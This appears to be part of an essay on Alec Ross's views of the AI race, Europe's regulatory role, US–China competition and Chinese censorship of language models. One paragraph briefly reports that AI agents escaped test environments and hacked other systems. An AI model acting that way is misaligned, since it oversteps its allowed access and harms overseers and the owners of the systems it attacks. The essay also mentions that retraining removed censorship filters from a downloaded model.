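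The unit's largest purchase, JEDI, tested both views. The unit helped to design this ten-year, $10 billion project to move many military networks to a private company's cloud. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Oracle sued, IBM filed a protest and members of Congress were sceptical, though Lynch said he "would never have changed a single thing". Oracle complained, among other things, that a member of Lynch's team had come from Amazon, one of the bidders, and later returned there. Oracle lost in court, but Amazon also sued after Microsoft won the contract. The Pentagon cancelled the project in July 2021, two months before Ross's Atlantic article.

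JEDI mostly supports the sceptics. The Pentagon had skilled engineers with direct access to the defense secretary, and it still could not complete the purchase. Short tours added to the trouble, since people who come from industry and expect to return may help choose between their past and future employers. The failures the Belfer Center cites are weaker evidence than they look, because the agencies responsible had slow procurement as well as too few engineers. Still, faster procurement would help only if someone in government could tell good software from bad, so Ross's demand is reasonable as part of a larger reform.

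Whom the government hires matters too. The Belfer Center wants experienced technologists, whereas Tech Force, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, especially seeks people early in their careers. Young engineers can write good code, but they are less likely to have overseen a large contract or told a senior official that a project should stop. They will also leave after a few years, and someone else will have to maintain what they built. The Defense Digital Service had only a few dozen people, and it left too few records for auditors to judge half the projects they examined. The new programmes are larger, sending hundreds of engineers into offices and military units across the department.

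## The AI race and Ross's advice to Europe in the mid-2020s

Ross discussed the AI race in an Italian interview and called Europe's preference for regulating AI over developing it "pathetic and embarrassing". The copy on the Italian website Creatori di Futuro, *Patetico il ruolo dell'Europa sull'Ai*, is undated and omits the original publisher's name. The interview is probably from early 2024, because the interviewer mentions that Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, had quadrupled in value within a year.

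Ross thought the boom in AI investment was justified. He cited research suggesting that widespread use of AI could add 1.5 percent to annual productivity growth for ten years and almost $7 trillion to world output, figures that match a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast. Few people had heard of Nvidia five years earlier, and Ross saw its rise as evidence that the United States keeps producing dominant technology companies. He said the real danger was thinking mainly about risk, and he blamed Italy's weak growth partly on savings left idle in bank accounts.

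He then compared the AI race to a football match between an American and a Chinese team. The Europeans, he said, chose to referee instead of fielding a team. A referee can influence the result, especially by refereeing badly, but never wins. Ross accepts that AI needs reasonable rules. But unless Europe wants to be an "economic colony" of the US and China, he said, it needs fewer lawyers, politicians, philosophers and bureaucrats writing rules, and more entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and engineers. He used the same image on 8 March 2024 in *Il futuro parte da Bologna* (Cumani, 2024), saying that Italy and Europe can "absolutely" compete if they put a team on the field.

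### Who invests more

Ross's first reason for ranking the United States ahead was that it was investing 65 billion that year, compared with China's 35 billion. He gave neither a currency nor a source. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, counted about $67 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2023 and about $8 billion in China. Ross's American figure is close to Stanford's, but his Chinese figure is more than four times as high. He may have been using a broader count that included government money. If he meant private investment, he greatly understated the American lead.

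That lead then grew. Making Pharma Industry's *Geopolitics of artificial intelligence* puts investment in 2024 at more than $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, the same amounts as in Stanford's next edition. It also puts Europe's investment at more than $19 billion, up 60 percent in a year and about twice China's. By private investment alone, Europe would count as a stronger competitor than China.

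The likely explanation is that this measure leaves out government funds, which matter a great deal in China, and what large companies spend out of their own profits. The biggest American technology companies alone were due to spend nearly $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025). High spending doesn't guarantee a return. The magazine reports that Elon Musk's company xAI was spending about $1 billion a month on its models and expected $500 million in revenue for the whole year.

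Computing capacity is a better guide to Europe's position. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's future with AI, puts US capacity at 17.3 gigawatts and Europe's at 1.4. That twelvefold gap is about twice the gap in private investment, and it is stronger evidence for Ross's worry about Europe than his own numbers are.

### Language models and censorship

Ross's second reason was that the United States was far ahead in generative AI, which produces text and images. He said the Chinese dislike large language models, which learn from text to generate language, because they are very hard to censor. He added that Beijing will limit whatever it cannot censor or control.

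This was already doubtful when he said it. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by the end of January 2024 regulators had approved more than 40 models for public use. A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) discusses the global turbulence that followed. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

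Chinese companies have kept releasing strong open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A month later, the model led all other open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The strongest models are still American, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind.

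China censors these models in several stages. The 2023 rules require their output to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard from February 2024 specifies how to test for this. Developers must discard any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, and keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. Human reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5 percent of a second set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

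Companies then add filters to their apps. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer sensitive questions and then delete the text. These filters run on the company's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include them. The copy still has the behavior it learned in training, but users can retrain it. Perplexity, an American search company, did this in February 2025 and released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that answers questions about Chinese politics.

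The 2023 rules exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public in China. Beijing can therefore control what most Chinese users see while Chinese companies give the models away abroad. The government also promotes this openness as foreign policy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai and promoted a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The columnist Claudio Baroni contrasts Xi's open-source offer with Donald Trump's closed model in Giornale di Brescia's *Usa-Cina, guerra fredda dell'Ai*.

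Ross was right that the Chinese government restricts what it cannot control, but he underestimated how well it can control language models, just as he did with the internet in 2012. That control has gaps, since a skilled user in China can run a retrained model at home and a developer can't easily remove a subject from a model. When Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. But the government can tolerate these gaps as long as most people use the approved apps, and its own standard allows one bad answer in ten.

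These releases also don't fit neatly on Ross's open–closed axis, because Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to use and alter while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Publishing a model is not the openness Ross had in mind, since it gives nobody in China the right to dissent, but it shows that a closed society can gain from a worldwide exchange of technical ideas without loosening its politics.

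### State and private surveillance

Asked what Europe should do, Ross criticized both the Chinese and Californian models. He said China's authoritarian government offers stability in return for total surveillance, a bargain he had described in *The Raging 2020s*. California's young entrepreneurs, in his account, have built an entirely private surveillance model with addictive products, and he said he was addicted himself. Their users give up financial rather than political power, which he said has made a few owners into a global elite with wealth and influence that would have been unthinkable a few decades ago. He said neither model is right for Europe, which needs its own social contract.

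Ross had changed his mind about private surveillance since 2016, when he expected people to get used to leaving a trail of data. But the Chinese model is more dangerous than the Californian one, because someone who angers the state may face the police rather than just lose an account. The two models are also less separate than Ross's comparison suggests, because governments can demand the data that companies collect. Snowden's documents showed that the National Security Agency was obtaining users' data from Google, Facebook and Apple.

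Ross wanted to use tax to address the power of technology companies. He said that before anyone talks of breaking them up, they should pay their fair share and stop hiding profits in tax havens. Small companies pay a larger percentage because they don't have large teams of lawyers and accountants. Making the technology companies pay more would reduce their owners' wealth, but it would do nothing about surveillance, since a company that pays its taxes can still collect the same data.

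Europe's main protection against both models is the regulation that irritates Ross. Its privacy law, in force since 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Since February 2025 the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has banned social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorism and missing persons. A social contract that gives citizens some power over companies and governments needs rules like these, and Ross never specifies which ones he considers reasonable. His best reply would be that rules alone leave Europeans to choose between two foreign suppliers, neither of which shares their idea of the social contract.

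### What the referee can do

The economist Gianmarco Ottaviano also casts Europe as the arbiter of rules. In *The Big Data Game*, he sees some leverage in that position but warns that Europe could be crushed if it doesn't develop its own technology. The leverage is supposed to come from the size of the European market. A company that finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a special version for Europe will follow European rules everywhere, as many companies did with parts of the privacy law.

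So far this has worked less well with AI. According to Real Instituto Elcano's *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025), the large platforms did not want to apply the AI Act outside the EU, and the United States had ended any hope that its rules would converge with Europe's. Even inside the EU, Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the voluntary code on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

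Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the formal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In December the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests, so the first big case may show how broadly the law applies.

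The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also weakens one argument for regulating early, that predictable rules attract investors. Alessio Butti, the Italian government's undersecretary for innovation, had made that argument to Start Magazine in late 2025, when he said the Act would apply in full from 2 August 2026.

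Ross's comparison of Europe to a referee understates its power, since the Commission can now bar an AI model from the EU market. But barring a leading model would also hurt the European companies that rely on it, and the threat is less credible if they have no alternative. Europe's power as a regulator therefore depends partly on having the technology Ross wants it to build.

### Colony or customer

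Two years after Ross warned that Europe could become an economic colony, the Trump administration limited access to Anthropic's most advanced models for people without US citizenship. *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica* (da Empoli, 2026) describes the shock in Europe, which has no models of comparable quality. The restriction is the best evidence for Ross's warning, since a decision in Washington limited what Europeans could use. In his conversation with Cumani, Ross had said he hoped and prayed for Trump's defeat.

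Da Empoli nevertheless warns against the easy appeal of technological sovereignty. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) defines such sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. Europe already has some of this power. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the American and Chinese AI industries both want them. Yet under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the best of these machines from China since 2019, which suggests that a country with a vital technology doesn't always decide who gets it.

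Chinese open-weight models offer Europe another way to reduce its dependence on America. In *Europe 2031*, officials in Brussels are encouraged by DeepSeek because anyone can run its model on their own equipment. More cautious observers reply that American companies regularly make similar efficiency gains, and that American chip controls will hold DeepSeek back. The officials' hope is partly justified, because nobody can switch off a model that Europeans have already downloaded. But Europeans need data centres to run it, and its developer may keep the next version private.

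Ross's examples of a European team are modest. He named two Bologna companies, Cubbit, which offers decentralised cloud services as an alternative to the American and Chinese giants, and Musixmatch, which he praised for integrating AI. Neither competes with OpenAI or DeepSeek to build the most capable general model. The French company Mistral does build general models, so Europe already had a competitor when Ross spoke, though a much smaller one. Butti wants Europe to compete in factories, health care and energy networks. But as proof that investors are coming to Italy, he cites new Amazon and Microsoft data centres, which add capacity without making Italy less dependent on foreign companies.

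Lack of money for growing companies is a real problem, and Ross still raises it. He has a stake in the issue as a board partner at a venture capital firm (Amplo according to his website, Collective Global according to the Italian literary festival Festivaletteratura in 2026). His book *The Italian Dream* came out in Italy in 2026, and Bologna Business School's *Book Launch* (2026) advertised a discussion of Europe's future. In *Il sogno italiano deve ripartire con metodo* (Bertini, 2026), he asks for more capital for growing companies and more responsibility for young people. He also complains that Italian self-pity is so cultured that people can explain perfectly why everything is impossible.

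The book blames Italy's thirty years of stagnation mainly on lost confidence. According to Salvati's review (2026), Ross wants growth based on Italy's own strengths, such as beauty, creativity and community, rather than on imitating other systems. This agrees with his earlier call for a European model, but it fits less well with blaming the people who write the rules. He lists the Netherlands among the places that attract frustrated young Italians, but it applies the same EU laws on data and AI as Italy, so those laws can't explain why they leave Italy for it. The AI Act can't have caused the lag Ross described either, because it only came into force in August 2024. Older rules may have contributed, but he gives no evidence that they mattered more than scarce capital or a market divided among many countries and languages.

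### One race or several

It isn't clear that the AI race has a single prize or will have a final result. GZERO Media's *What is the "AI race" anyway?* (2026) traces the competition from tensions between Washington and Beijing down to local politics over where to build data centres. Euronews' *Stati Uniti contro Cina* (2026) instead describes a world dividing into AI blocs, which could last for decades without anyone winning.

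Some observers think the United States and China have different goals for AI. Eric Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work, while China cared much more about using existing technology. That month China's government published its AI Plus plan, which aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across 70 percent of key areas of the economy and society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country can meet such targets with models some months behind the best.

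However, the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have both said they are working towards artificial general intelligence, and they want the same advanced chips as their American rivals. Washington restricts sales of those chips because it believes a lead in AI will bring military and economic power. Even if Beijing began with different goals, these restrictions push it to compete for chips and for the best models. The two countries are therefore racing to build the most capable models, though they plan to use them differently.

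Europe's best course depends on which of these contests matters more. If most of the benefit comes from using AI in hospitals and factories, Europe can do well with models others have built, and companies like Musixmatch are a sensible place to start. If the greatest advantages go to whoever owns the most capable models, Europe will need far more computing power and its own frontier developer, because the owners can decide who may use their models, as the Americans did in 2026.
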